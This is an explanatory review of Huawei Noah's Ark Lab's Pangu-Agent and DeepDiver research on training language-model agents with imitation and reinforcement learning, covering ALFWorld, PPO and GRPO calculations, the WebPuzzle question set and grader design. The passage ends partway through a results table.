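# Pangu-Agent and Pangu DeepDiver: Huawei Noah's Ark Lab's research on language-model agents

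## Background: training language models to act

Pangu-Agent and Pangu DeepDiver are research projects on language-model agents from Noah's Ark Lab, the AI research centre of the Chinese technology company Huawei. A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when it acts in several steps and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Pangu-Agent, which appeared in December 2023, is a framework for building agents out of reasoning steps and then training them with rewards, mostly in small simulated worlds. DeepDiver, which appeared in May 2025, trains a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to search the live web, and to search more intensively when a question is harder.

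Pangu-Agent and Pangu DeepDiver address the same problem, seventeen months apart. In both, the researchers start with a model that writes fluently but acts badly, train it to imitate good examples, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Pangu-Agent works in environments such as a simulated kitchen, which responds to a command the same way every time, while DeepDiver searches the web, where many pages are outdated, irrelevant or contradict one another.

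### Noah's Ark Lab and its teams

The lab dates from 2012, when the computer scientist Qiang Yang became its head, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yang Qiang*. Hang Li, recruiting for it in *Research Positions Available at Noah's Ark Lab of Huawei Technologies* (2014), described a lab based in Hong Kong that worked on information retrieval, language processing and machine learning. City News Service later reported that it had more than 300 scientists in 12 cities, with a branch in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. The Hong Kong team was still hiring in 2023, when a robotics researcher announced in *I will join Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (Hong Kong)* that he was moving to its offices in the Hong Kong Science Park. The lab also has a London group; Beechey, a research scientist, gives his address as "Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, London".

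Both papers give the lab's name without a city, so working out which team wrote each one takes some inference. *Pangu-Agent* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2023) has sixteen authors from the lab, University College London and Oxford, and four of the university researchers did the work as Huawei interns. One of the corresponding authors, Haitham Bou-Ammar, leads the reinforcement learning team at Huawei's British research arm, according to Robohub's *Haitham Bou-Ammar*. The project was therefore very probably run in London, though some of its authors may have worked elsewhere.

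*Pangu DeepDiver*, by Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), has eleven authors, all from the lab, and none of them worked on Pangu-Agent. Its sample questions are in Chinese and some of its data comes from users of Huawei's digital assistant, which suggests that the team was in China, though it is unclear whether it was in Shenzhen, Hong Kong or several places. The last author listed on the preprint is Yunhe Wang, who had become director of the lab two months earlier. The final version, *DeepDiver*, by Shi, Tan and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 with nine authors, and Wang is not among them. Wang resigned in March 2026 and founded a company that makes AI agents, as Li Na reported in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (2026).

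### A kitchen made of text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. The player types commands and reads descriptions of what happened. The six kinds of task include heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks set in rooms that don't appear in training.

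The agent first receives the goal and an *observation*, which lists the furniture in the room but not what is inside the cupboards. Ordinary software around the model then combines the goal, the observation and usually the permitted commands into a *prompt*, the text that the model will continue. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reproduces a prompt for ALFWorld that permits ten commands, including "go to", "take", "open", "clean" and "look". The model writes "go to countertop 1", which the software reads as an *action* and passes to the simulator. The simulator returns a new observation that lists a mug and a loaf of bread but no apple, so the agent has to look elsewhere.

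A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent needs to remember must go back into the prompt. The *memory* is this stored record of observations, actions and perhaps notes. Without it, an agent could open the same empty cupboard repeatedly. An agent with a memory can still get stuck. When a command fails, ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" with no explanation, and Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat the failed one. They had their agent try alternative wordings after a failure.

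After some number of steps the attempt ends, and the simulator gives a *reward*: 1 if a clean apple is in the fridge, 0 if not. In this simple scheme, an agent that finds the apple but forgets to wash it gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. One complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final action, is called a *rollout*.

### Better prompts, then imitation

The easiest way to improve such an agent is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples, such as a full record of somebody putting a washed pear in a cupboard. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, either by including examples that do so or by asking for it. *ReAct* (2022) brought this into the action loop. Formally, it adds the set of all sentences to the set of possible actions. A sentence such as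 "the apple must be washed before it goes in the fridge, so find the sink next" changes nothing in the kitchen, but it stays in the record and influences the next command.

How much of the benefit comes from the reasoning is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that varied the examples and the written thoughts separately. On ALFWorld, performance depended on how closely the solved examples resembled the new task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts said. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that is right, a prompt that works well for the apple may be of little use for a lamp. It is also a reason to change the model itself, so that its competence no longer depends on three well-chosen examples. Another drawback of long prompts is that the software sends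 them again at every step, and they use up the limited length of text that a model can read.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to imitate example outputs. The trainer takes records of successful attempts and adjusts the parameters so that each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. An agent's record also contains text the agent didn't write, which comes from the simulator or, in DeepDiver's case, from web pages. The trainer leaves this text out of the calculation because there is little point in teaching the model to predict it.

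People can write the examples for fine-tuning, but this is slow. Developers can also run the model many times, discard its failed attempts and train it on the rest. In a third method, called distillation, a stronger model writes the answers. This passes on skills quickly, provided that a stronger model exists and someone pays to run it. Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, as the teacher for their 7-billion-parameter model.

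A well-known weakness of imitation is that the records only show what an expert does in situations the expert reached, and a learner soon gets into others. Shridhar and colleagues tested this with two identical agents, small by today's standards. One learned from a fixed collection of expert demonstrations. The other played the text games itself while the expert supplied the right command for the situations it got into. They trained both agents on the same number of episodes, then tested them in the 3D version of the simulator without further training. Across all six task types, the agent that had practised succeeded in 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in unfamiliar ones, against 6% and 5% for the other. Practice clearly helped, although all the scores were low, partly because recognising objects in images was difficult.

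### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model practise without an expert. The model tries different actions, and training makes those that earned reward more likely. RL usually requires the most computation of these methods, because the model must generate many rollouts and most of them provide little useful training signal. But the model can find solutions that don't appear in any demonstration.

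It is hard to decide which actions deserve credit for the result. If an attempt with twelve commands ends with the apple in the fridge, only some of the twelve commands were needed. RL algorithms use a quantity called the *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected result and how much they let the model change in one update.

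PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the method that Christianos and colleagues used. It comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Write ρ for the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is a small number. Say that ε is 0.2, that the model currently writes "go to sink 1" with probability 0.30 in some situation, and that this turned out to be a good move. Raising the probability to 0.36 improves the objective. Raising it further brings nothing more, so there is no incentive to make a huge change on the strength of one lucky attempt. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), the clipping is a cheap approximation to an older method, TRPO,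 which restrained each update with heavier mathematics.

The expectation in PPO comes from a critic, a learned estimate of how well the attempt is going. If the agent is holding the apple and standing at the sink, a decent critic might put the chance of success at 0.7. If the attempt then fails, the agent's later actions were probably poor. The critic gives some guidance partway through a long attempt, before any reward arrives. But it also needs training, and a bad critic misleads the model.

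*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant without a critic, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, and with it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepDiver uses GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

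A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the rewards in the group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

If only the first of four attempts at the apple task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) With three successes and one failure, each success gets about 0.58 and the failure about −1.73, so in both cases the attempt with the rarer outcome affects training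 more than any of the others.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as a necessary step like washing the apple. This should average out over many groups. GRPO is still the usual baseline for newer methods. For example, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a gain of 6.0 percentage points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

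If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and no rollout has an advantage over another, so the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if all four succeed, which is why the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. PPO also has trouble when no attempt earns a reward, because nothing in the critic's training data would lead it to predict one.

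For an untrained model, groups in which every attempt fails can be the normal case. The apple task needs at least seven correct commands: go to the apple, take it, go to the sink, clean it, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in. If the model had a one-in-five chance of getting each command right and could not retry, it would complete the task about once in 78,000 attempts. This is a rough estimate, because real agents can recover from some mistakes, but it shows how quickly the chance of success shrinks as steps are added. It also means that a little initial ability can help a lot. In Christianos and colleagues' tests, reward alone took a model from 0 to 4% on ALFWorld, while on one task in BabyAI, a simpler grid world, a model that began at 4% reached 69%. The usual remedy is to start with SFT, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then train with the reward.

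### Searching in a loop

Web search fits the same scheme. The action is a query, the observation is the text of the returned pages, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. Developers have long used retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a language model documents to read before it answers. The basic form uses one search, at the start. In iterative retrieval, the model reasons, searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer.

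A user might ask which museum in the birthplace of the Sydney Opera House's architect stays open latest on Fridays. In the first round, the model writes a note that it must identify the architect, searches, and finds that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen. The question, note, query and pages all go into the record. In the second round, it searches for opening hours and finds two travel sites that disagree. Rather than hastily picking one, a careful model runs another round to check the museums' own pages before answering. The loop doesn't fix the number of rounds in advance, so the model also needs the skill of judging when to stop.

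Researchers who trained models to search in this way mostly used question sets built on Wikipedia, such as HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Shi and colleagues object that language models can answer many of these questions from what they already know. Wikipedia is standard training material, so a model asked only where Utzon was born may well answer "Copenhagen" without searching. A good score then reflects an unknown mixture of memory and searching. Answering from memory also makes it harder to train the model to search. If one attempt answers from memory, three others search first, and all four are right, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so these attempts do not teach the model to favor searching.

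They also object that an encyclopedia is too clean. It seldom contradicts itself on facts such as a person's birthplace and contains no advertising, so a model that trains with one has little need to compare sources or filter out junk.

Part of this problem can be fixed while still using Wikipedia. Researchers can run the model with search switched off and discard the questions it still answers correctly, and Shi and colleagues checked that even their own Wikipedia-based questions required a search. A fixed copy of Wikipedia also lets two teams run the same test a year apart and compare the results, whereas information on the live web may change in that time.

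## Pangu-Agent: reasoning steps and rewards in one framework

Christianos and colleagues wanted a single framework that could express the prompting methods of 2023, such as ReAct, and also train the model that carried them out. They begin with the usual objective of reinforcement learning. A *policy* π chooses the actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

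max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The objective leaves out whatever happens between seeing and acting. Pangu-Agent therefore adds a second set of functions, μ, and maximises the same sum over both:

max over π and μ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The policy π is the *extrinsic function*, which chooses an action in the outside environment. The functions in μ are *intrinsic functions*, which change only the agent's memory. Thinking, planning, reflecting on a mistake, calling a tool and storing an observation are all intrinsic functions.

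Intrinsic functions can follow one another in any order. In slightly simplified notation, with o for the new observation and M for the memory, one time step runs

M⁰ = μ₀(o, old M), M¹ = μ₁(M⁰), …, Mᴷ = μ_K(Mᴷ⁻¹)

and the extrinsic function turns the last version of the memory into an action in three stages. A template f builds a prompt, the language model samples some text y, and a parser F extracts a command that the environment accepts:

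y ~ LLM( f(Mᴷ) ), action = F(y)

The parser is needed because a simulator can't execute "I think the sink is the place to go".

ReAct fits this scheme with three intrinsic functions. In the apple task, μ₀ adds the latest observation to the memory. Then μ₁ prompts the model to choose between thinking first and acting immediately. If the model chooses to think, μ₂ writes a thought into the memory, perhaps that the apple still needs washing. Otherwise, μ₂ does nothing. Finally, π reads the memory and produces "go to sink 1". The original ReAct counted thoughts as actions, but Pangu-Agent moves them into the memory functions, so the formula separates changes to the agent's memory from actions in the environment.

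A developer writes such a sequence in a short configuration file. Adding one line for "Reflect" before "Act" produces a different agent. A component called DecisionFlow lets the model choose among several methods at every step.

### One value for each command

Training such an agent with PPO is complicated because a language model produces tokens, but the environment responds only to complete commands. In the paper's example, the command "Move Right" consists of three tokens ("Move", a space and "Right"), and it makes little sense to evaluate the space on its own.

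PPO normally gets its advantages from a method called generalised advantage estimation, which adds up a series of surprises. The surprise δ at a step is the reward received plus the critic's value for the new situation, minus its value for the old one. Christianos and colleagues changed the sum so that it counts actions instead of tokens. For the token at position t,

A_t = Σ (λγ)^(σ(n) − σ(t)) · δ_σ(n), summed over those n ≥ t that are the last token of an action

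where σ(n) is the number of the action to which token n belongs, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much later surprises count. For all three tokens of "Move Right", the first term of the sum is the surprise that follows "Right", and the later terms are identical as well. All three tokens therefore share one advantage.

Suppose "Move Right" raises the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second command, also three tokens long, ends the task with a reward of 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the surprises are 0.2 and 0.3, and each token of "Move Right" gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47. If the sum counted tokens, the final surprise would be five steps from "Move", and its weight there would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of 0.9. Longer commands would then get less credit for later success just because of their length. The argument is sensible, but Christianos and colleagues didn't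 run the same training with the ordinary estimator, so their results don't show how much the change contributed.

### Do extra reasoning steps help?

Before training anything, Christianos and colleagues compared prompting methods on seven models: GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 2, two versions of OpenChat, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B. None came from Huawei's own family of language models, which is also called Pangu. The six tasks were ALFWorld, BabyAI, HotpotQA, the imitation shopping site WebShop, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and the programming test HumanEval. They ran each combination three times.

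Four of the methods are simple and call the model once per action: a direct question, a request to think step by step, solved examples, and solved examples with written reasoning (few-shot chain of thought). The other five, which the paper calls composite, add steps. ReAct and Reflect add a thought or a self-criticism. Self-consistency prompts the model with the same question several times and takes the most common answer. SwiftSage acts quickly until five steps in a row bring no reward, then uses a stronger model to make a plan. Least-to-Most splits a question into smaller ones.

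The paper concludes that composite methods "tend to outperform" the simple ones. This holds against the weaker simple methods, but few-shot chain of thought is the fairer comparison, since four of the five composite methods are built on it. Some methods also skip some tasks, so the averages printed in the paper aren't always comparable. Recalculated over the tasks that both methods attempted, they look like this:

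| Method, compared with few-shot chain of thought | Tasks in common | Models with a higher average | Change in average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 | 0 of 7 | −10.1 to −0.3 |
| Reflect | 6 | 0 of 7 | −15.9 to −0.9 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 6 of 7 | −0.1 to +6.4 |
| SwiftSage | 3 | 4 of 6 | −2.9 to +8.4 |
| Least-to-Most | 3 | 0 of 7 | −24.1 to −10.5 |

Three of the five composite methods lowered every model's average score. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-consistency, which requires five samples for each answer, helped, and the gain came from question answering. It raised the scores of all seven models on GSM8K and HotpotQA, while on ALFWorld it raised two, lowered four and left one unchanged. SwiftSage helped the weaker models most. If the stronger model that wrote its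 plans was much better than the model being tested, some of that gain came from the stronger model rather than the reasoning structure.

The team modified several of the methods, so these results don't cleanly measure the originals. In its Reflect method, the agent criticises itself at every step and keeps no memory of earlier attempts, whereas in the method it adapts, the agent reflects after failures and uses the lessons in later attempts. Reflect also adds text to the prompt, which hurts performance when pages are long. On WebShop, GPT-3.5 scored 38.9 with few-shot chain of thought and 0.9 with Reflect.

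An appendix on tree search, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and evaluates each, supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 got 69.2% on GSM8K without search and between 61.4% and 65.5% with it. A version of Llama 2-7B with a specially trained evaluator rose from 41.4% to about 54%. The paper attributes GPT-3.5's drop to its poor judgment of its own work, which seems right. This suggests that more reasoning steps are of limited use until the model is trained to take them well.

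### Training on successes, then on reward

The first training experiment kept the model's thoughts in the training data. OpenChat-3.5 attempted ALFWorld tasks with three different prompting methods, and the team fine-tuned it on the best of its successful attempts, then repeated the process with the improved model. On held-out tasks, success rose from 27% with few-shot chain of thought to 45%, 68% and 82% after one, two and three rounds.

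Christianos and colleagues then turned to reinforcement learning, arguing that training on full records with thoughts takes a lot of computation and soon brings diminishing returns. It does take a lot of computation, but the diminishing returns are less clear, since the three rounds added 18, 23 and 14 points. For the reinforcement learning experiment they used Llama 2-7B, a weaker model, and trained a separate copy for each of three tasks. They removed the thoughts from OpenChat-3.5's successful demonstrations, trained Llama to imitate only the actions, and then continued training with PPO.

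| Task | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| BabyAI, go to an object | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| BabyAI, go to a red or blue ball | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

ALFWorld scores are success rates. BabyAI gives lower rewards for slower solutions, so its score of 0.91 may correspond to a somewhat higher share of completed tasks. Imitation made a very large difference on ALFWorld but a small one in BabyAI's easier rooms. The ALFWorld test used only 50 episodes, so 88% means 44 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 94%. Sampling error of that size doesn't explain the gap between 88% and 4%.

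To speed up the rollouts, the team processed requests from many simulated environments together, used faster low-level code and stored intermediate results so the model wouldn't recompute them. These changes made generation with Llama 2-7B about three times as fast as with a standard library.

Christianos and colleagues also trained one Llama model on ALFWorld and ten BabyAI tasks together. It reached 82% on ALFWorld, close to the specialist's 88%. On the two BabyAI tasks in the table above, it scored 0.93 and 0.83, slightly better than the specialists. Its average score across all ten BabyAI tasks rose from 0.12 before training to 0.64 after SFT and 0.74 after RL. It scored zero throughout on one of the ten, a door-unlocking task for which the team had been unable to collect any successful demonstrations.

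On eight BabyAI tasks that the model had never trained on, the averages were 0.07, 0.38 and 0.44. Over all eighteen tasks, the final average was about 0.61. Scores on the unseen tasks varied greatly. The model scored 0.87 at finding a red ball with no other objects present, an easier version of a task it had practised, but mostly stayed below 0.25 on tasks that spread over several rooms. It had learned to put an object it was already carrying next to another one, scoring 0.66, but it scored 0.01 when it had to pick the object up first. So the skills transferred to close variants, but much less to tasks that required combining them.

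### The part of the objective that went untrained

The formula is meant to optimise the reasoning steps and the actions together, but in the reinforcement learning experiments PPO improved only the extrinsic function, the choice of command. The demonstrations contained no thoughts, and the intrinsic functions in use "ordered and arranged data from memory" and shortened the oldest entries when the prompt grew too long. The paper's conclusion describes the work as "independently optimising the intrinsic and extrinsic functions" and leaves joint training for the future.

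The OpenChat experiment comes closer to combining reasoning steps with rewards. It kept the thoughts and retrained only on successful attempts, so reward influenced the reasoning, though crudely. But it used a different model and no PPO, so comparing its 82% with Llama's 88% doesn't show whether the thoughts helped or hurt. The obvious missing experiment is to train a Llama model with PPO while it still writes its thoughts.

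Christianos and colleagues also defend the framework on the grounds that reasoning prompts produced the demonstrations, without which reinforcement learning made no progress on ALFWorld. That is true of their pipeline, but they didn't test whether demonstrations from ALFWorld's built-in programmed expert, which can supply correct commands, would have worked as well. There is good evidence that a model should learn from successes before it learns from reward, but much weaker evidence that it needs intrinsic functions to do so.

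The appendices contain nine short code listings but no link to a repository. They also report tests with two agents. GPT-3.5's score fell from 69.2% to 52.2% on GSM8K, and from 58.2% to 28.8% on HumanEval, when it could consult a second copy of itself playing the expert. The authors attribute this to errors that build up in the conversation. Pairs of GPT-4 agents also played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. With a direct prompt, they scored −12.0. The appendix calls this an average over both players, but each player loses 6 when both betray, so it must be their total, which means they betrayed each other every time. Neither the conclusion nor the appendices discuss safety, although the agent can write and run code and the stated long-term goal is an agent that works autonomously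 in the real world.

### ALFWorld since 2023

Later training methods have gone well past 88%. Most of the recent papers train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model about the size of Llama 2-7B but considerably more capable. In *AttnSR* (2026), it solves 26.6% of the held-out tasks before any training on ALFWorld, and PPO with a reward only at the end raises that to 91.2%. Llama 2-7B started at zero and reached 4% with the same approach. The imitation stage that Pangu-Agent needed has become optional, largely because newer models already succeed sometimes before training.

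Much of the recent work is about how to decide which step deserves the credit, the question behind Pangu-Agent's estimator. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this the core bottleneck and says it gets worse as attempts grow more complex.

The method closest to Pangu-Agent's estimator is the one Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Turn-PPO*, which treats the model's entire response in a turn as one action with one advantage. They argue that a critic learns poorly when it must handle both the one-token changes within a response and the whole blocks of text that arrive from the environment between responses. Unlike Pangu-Agent, they also apply this method to responses that contain long reasoning. *VAGEN* (2025) first estimates an advantage for each turn, then one for each token within it.

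Li and colleagues didn't use ALFWorld, but *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Li and colleagues' method there and got 94.3%. This is the closest test of Pangu-Agent's idea. With a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, one value per response beat one value per token on ALFWorld, but the token version was slightly ahead on WebShop. *VETTA* combines the two by using the turn's advantage to set the average for a response and the token values only to shift credit within it. That brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 95.5%. Pangu-Agent's choice therefore worked well for ALFWorld's short commands, but it isn't the best everywhere.

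Other methods give each step its own credit without a critic. One of them, GiGPO, looks for moments when several rollouts were in exactly the same situation and compares what happened next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, show how this can mislead. In a task that required a cooled pot, four attempts washed the pot instead, which was useless. One of the four succeeded anyway thanks to later steps, and GiGPO gave its washing step an advantage of 4.13. AdaStep multiplies such step-level credit by a weight

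w = (variance of expected results between actions) / (total variance of results)

so that the credit shrinks where luck and later decisions explain most of the difference. In the pot example, the advantage drops to 0.86. The method reaches 97.7% in familiar rooms and 93.3% in unfamiliar ones. *AttnSR* keeps PPO's critic and adds small rewards to earlier steps according to how much attention the model paid to them when it wrote its final response. That raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, or from 250 to 266 of 274 tasks.

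In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the scarcity of successes. They start the agent near the end of a successful demonstration, for example at the fridge with a clean apple, and move the starting point back once the agent can reliably finish from there. They report 96.1%. Like Pangu-Agent, the method depends on successful examples, but it uses them as starting points for practice.

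Kun Shao, who managed the Pangu-Agent project, is a corresponding author of *AdaStep* and now works at Xiaomi. Between the two projects, he worked with other Pangu-Agent authors on agents that operate phone apps, the subject of *Beyond Syntax* by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026). But neither *AdaStep* nor *VETTA* cites Pangu-Agent, so Pangu-Agent's version of step-level credit probably had little direct influence on them.

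Comparing these percentages across papers is risky. *AttnSR* tests on 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones, while *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the 140 familiar-room tasks. Results labelled "PPO" for the same Qwen model range from about 43% in familiar rooms in Wang and colleagues' tests to 91.2% overall in *AttnSR*. This is partly because the implementations differ in how they pass the final reward back through the attempt.

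Scores from prompting alone vary even more. Wang and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, a recent frontier model, solves about 95% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with a ReAct prompt and no ALFWorld training, and that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solves 81%. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scores 14.9% with ReAct. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion, scores 20.1% in the same paper. It solves nearly all the tasks that only require moving an object, but none that involve cleaning, heating or cooling one, which suggests a problem with particular commands or the prompt rather than a general inability to plan. Because the set-up alone can make this much difference, the nine-point gap between Pangu-Agent's 88% and the best recent scores is weak evidence about the training methods themselves.

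## DeepDiver: learning when to search the live web

A model that searches the web must judge when to stop, unlike an agent in ALFWorld, and Shi and colleagues argue that earlier models stop too soon. They say these models lack *search intensity scaling* (SIS), the ability to search more often and more widely as a question demands more information. The final version of the paper, a NeurIPS spotlight, describes SIS as "emergent". That claim needs checking because the reward includes a bonus for successful searches.

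### WebPuzzle

The team built a question set, WebPuzzle, with 23,684 training questions and 275 test questions. A language model wrote cross-page questions and riddles from Wikipedia and from web pages that Huawei's digital assistant had retrieved for real users.

For a cross-page question, the model extracts facts from web pages and writes a question, an answer and a grading checklist. In one example, the question is how much an ordinary adult 125 cm tall would pay for a Halloween night ticket at Happy Valley, a theme park in Shenzhen, on 31 October 2024. The answer is 149 yuan, and the height is presumably included because a careless searcher might give the child's price instead. The team used only open web pages for these questions because those based on Wikipedia articles were too easy.

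To write a riddle, the model starts from the answer, picks out distinctive facts about it and makes them vaguer. One riddle describes a Chinese social media app that gained unexpected attention because of a US government ban. Its new users called themselves refugees, it briefly topped Apple's download chart ahead of ChatGPT, and its parent company is in Shanghai. The answer is Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. A model trained on news from early 2025 could answer this from memory, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that WebPuzzle may lose its value as newer models are trained on its sources.

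The team graded difficulty by having DeepSeek-R1 attempt each question four times with search. A question was easy if the model answered it correctly all four times, medium if two or three times, and hard if only once. Questions it never answered correctly, almost a third of the training set, were labelled "outliers". The team chose 7,000 questions, mostly medium or hard with only 1,000 outliers, to avoid groups in which every attempt fails. However, the labels measure difficulty for DeepSeek-R1, not for the much smaller models being trained.

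Five annotators produced the 275-question test set from 500 candidate questions. Each question had to have one definite answer that was available online and took several searches to find. DeepSeek-R1 had failed all four attempts at 119 of the 275 questions.

### From imitation to live search

Shi and colleagues trained two models in the same way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Huawei's Pangu-7B-Reasoner. As with Pangu-Agent, training began with imitation. Both models learned from 5,500 examples with answers by DeepSeek-R1: 2,000 WebPuzzle questions, 300 questions from users of the assistant, 2,200 general reasoning problems, and 1,000 user queries with documents already attached.

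The instructions for DeepSeek-R1 already described much of the behaviour the team hoped to see, such as using the search engine as much as possible, comparing sources that disagree, and abandoning unproductive assumptions. So the models had seen examples of careful searching before reinforcement learning began.

The remaining 5,000 questions were for GRPO. At each training step, the model made 14 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 448 rollouts. Each rollout could include up to seven rounds of search. In each round, the model sent one to five queries to Bocha, a Chinese search service, which returned the top two results for each. As in fine-tuning, the trainer left the retrieved text out of the loss calculation.

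### Two graders

A program can't easily mark these answers by comparing strings, since "RedNote" and "Xiaohongshu" are both right. Many similar projects have used the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that feedback from a language model works substantially better as a training reward. Shi and colleagues also used a language model, Alibaba's qwen-turbo, in two ways:

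- The loose grader gives one score from 1 to 10, and a 6 or higher earns a reward of 1.
- The strict grader judges the answer three times with different prompts, checking it against the reference and the checklist. At least two of the three verdicts must be "correct".

Training began with the loose grader, which gives a weak model more successes to learn from. After about 80 steps the reward stopped rising. The team found no obvious fault in the learning rate, the search environment or the gradients, so they tried changing the grader. They continued training from the same checkpoint to step 120, with the loose grader in one run and the strict grader in another. The strict run's score on WebPuzzle rose from 29.1% to 37.6%, while the loose run hardly improved and lost 7 points on another test, FRAMES-zh.

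It makes sense that a lenient grader would eventually reward half-right answers. But the strict grader used in the last 40 training steps also scores the final test, so part of the 8.5-point gain may come from the model learning what that grader accepts. The experiment can't separate this effect from better searching.

### The bonus for searching

The reward also includes a bonus for search. If every attempt without search in a group of rollouts fails, each successful attempt with search gets an extra 1.0. The bonus is meant to teach the model to use the search engine when its memory isn't enough.

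Say the model makes 14 attempts at the Xiaohongshu riddle. Four answer from memory and are wrong. Ten search, of which seven are right and three wrong. With accuracy rewards alone, there are seven 1s and seven 0s. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the preprint's GRPO formula gives

right: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, wrong: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

The bonus turns the seven 1s into 2s. Now the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the result is

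right: (2 − 1) / 1 = +1, wrong: (0 − 1) / 1 = −1

The bonus changes nothing here, and the same would be true with other numbers. It applies only when no attempt without search is right, so every correct rollout in the group has searched and gets the bonus. All the accuracy rewards double, as do their mean and standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus exactly.

The bonus can matter if another reward varies within the group. DeepDiver also rewards output in a format that the software can read. Suppose this format reward is worth 1 point and three of the seven wrong attempts miss it. Without the bonus, the advantages are 0.90 for right answers, −0.36 for well-formed wrong ones and −1.62 for malformed ones. With the bonus, they are 0.96, −0.62 and −1.41. The bonus therefore makes accuracy count for more relative to format, but this effect is much weaker than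 the one intended.

This follows from the preprint's formulas, and the final version may differ. An unofficial summary of that version on the site Paper Notes defines the advantage as the reward minus the mean, without the division. In that case the bonus would double the riddle's advantages from ±0.5 to ±1, giving the riddle more weight in the update.

The preprint reports no run without the bonus. According to the same summary, the final version reports that the bonus applied 4.5% of the time in the first ten steps and 0.1% by steps 70 to 80. Search rounds increased mainly between steps 80 and 120, when the bonus was almost inactive, which supports the authors' view that the bonus didn't produce SIS. The strict grader, which took over at step 80, is a more likely cause, because answers the model hasn't checked are more likely to fail.

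### Against DeepSeek-R1

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs, with the average number of search rounds in brackets. C-SimpleQA has 500 short factual questions. FRAMES-zh has 230 questions and Bamboogle-zh has 71, all of which require combining facts and were translated into Chinese from Wikipedia-based sets.

| Model | WebPuzzle | C-SimpleQA | FRAMES-zh | Bamboogle-zh |
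|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no search | 32.7 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with search | 37.1 (1.48) | 84.8 (1.17) | 65.8 (1.31) | 79.3 (1.23) |
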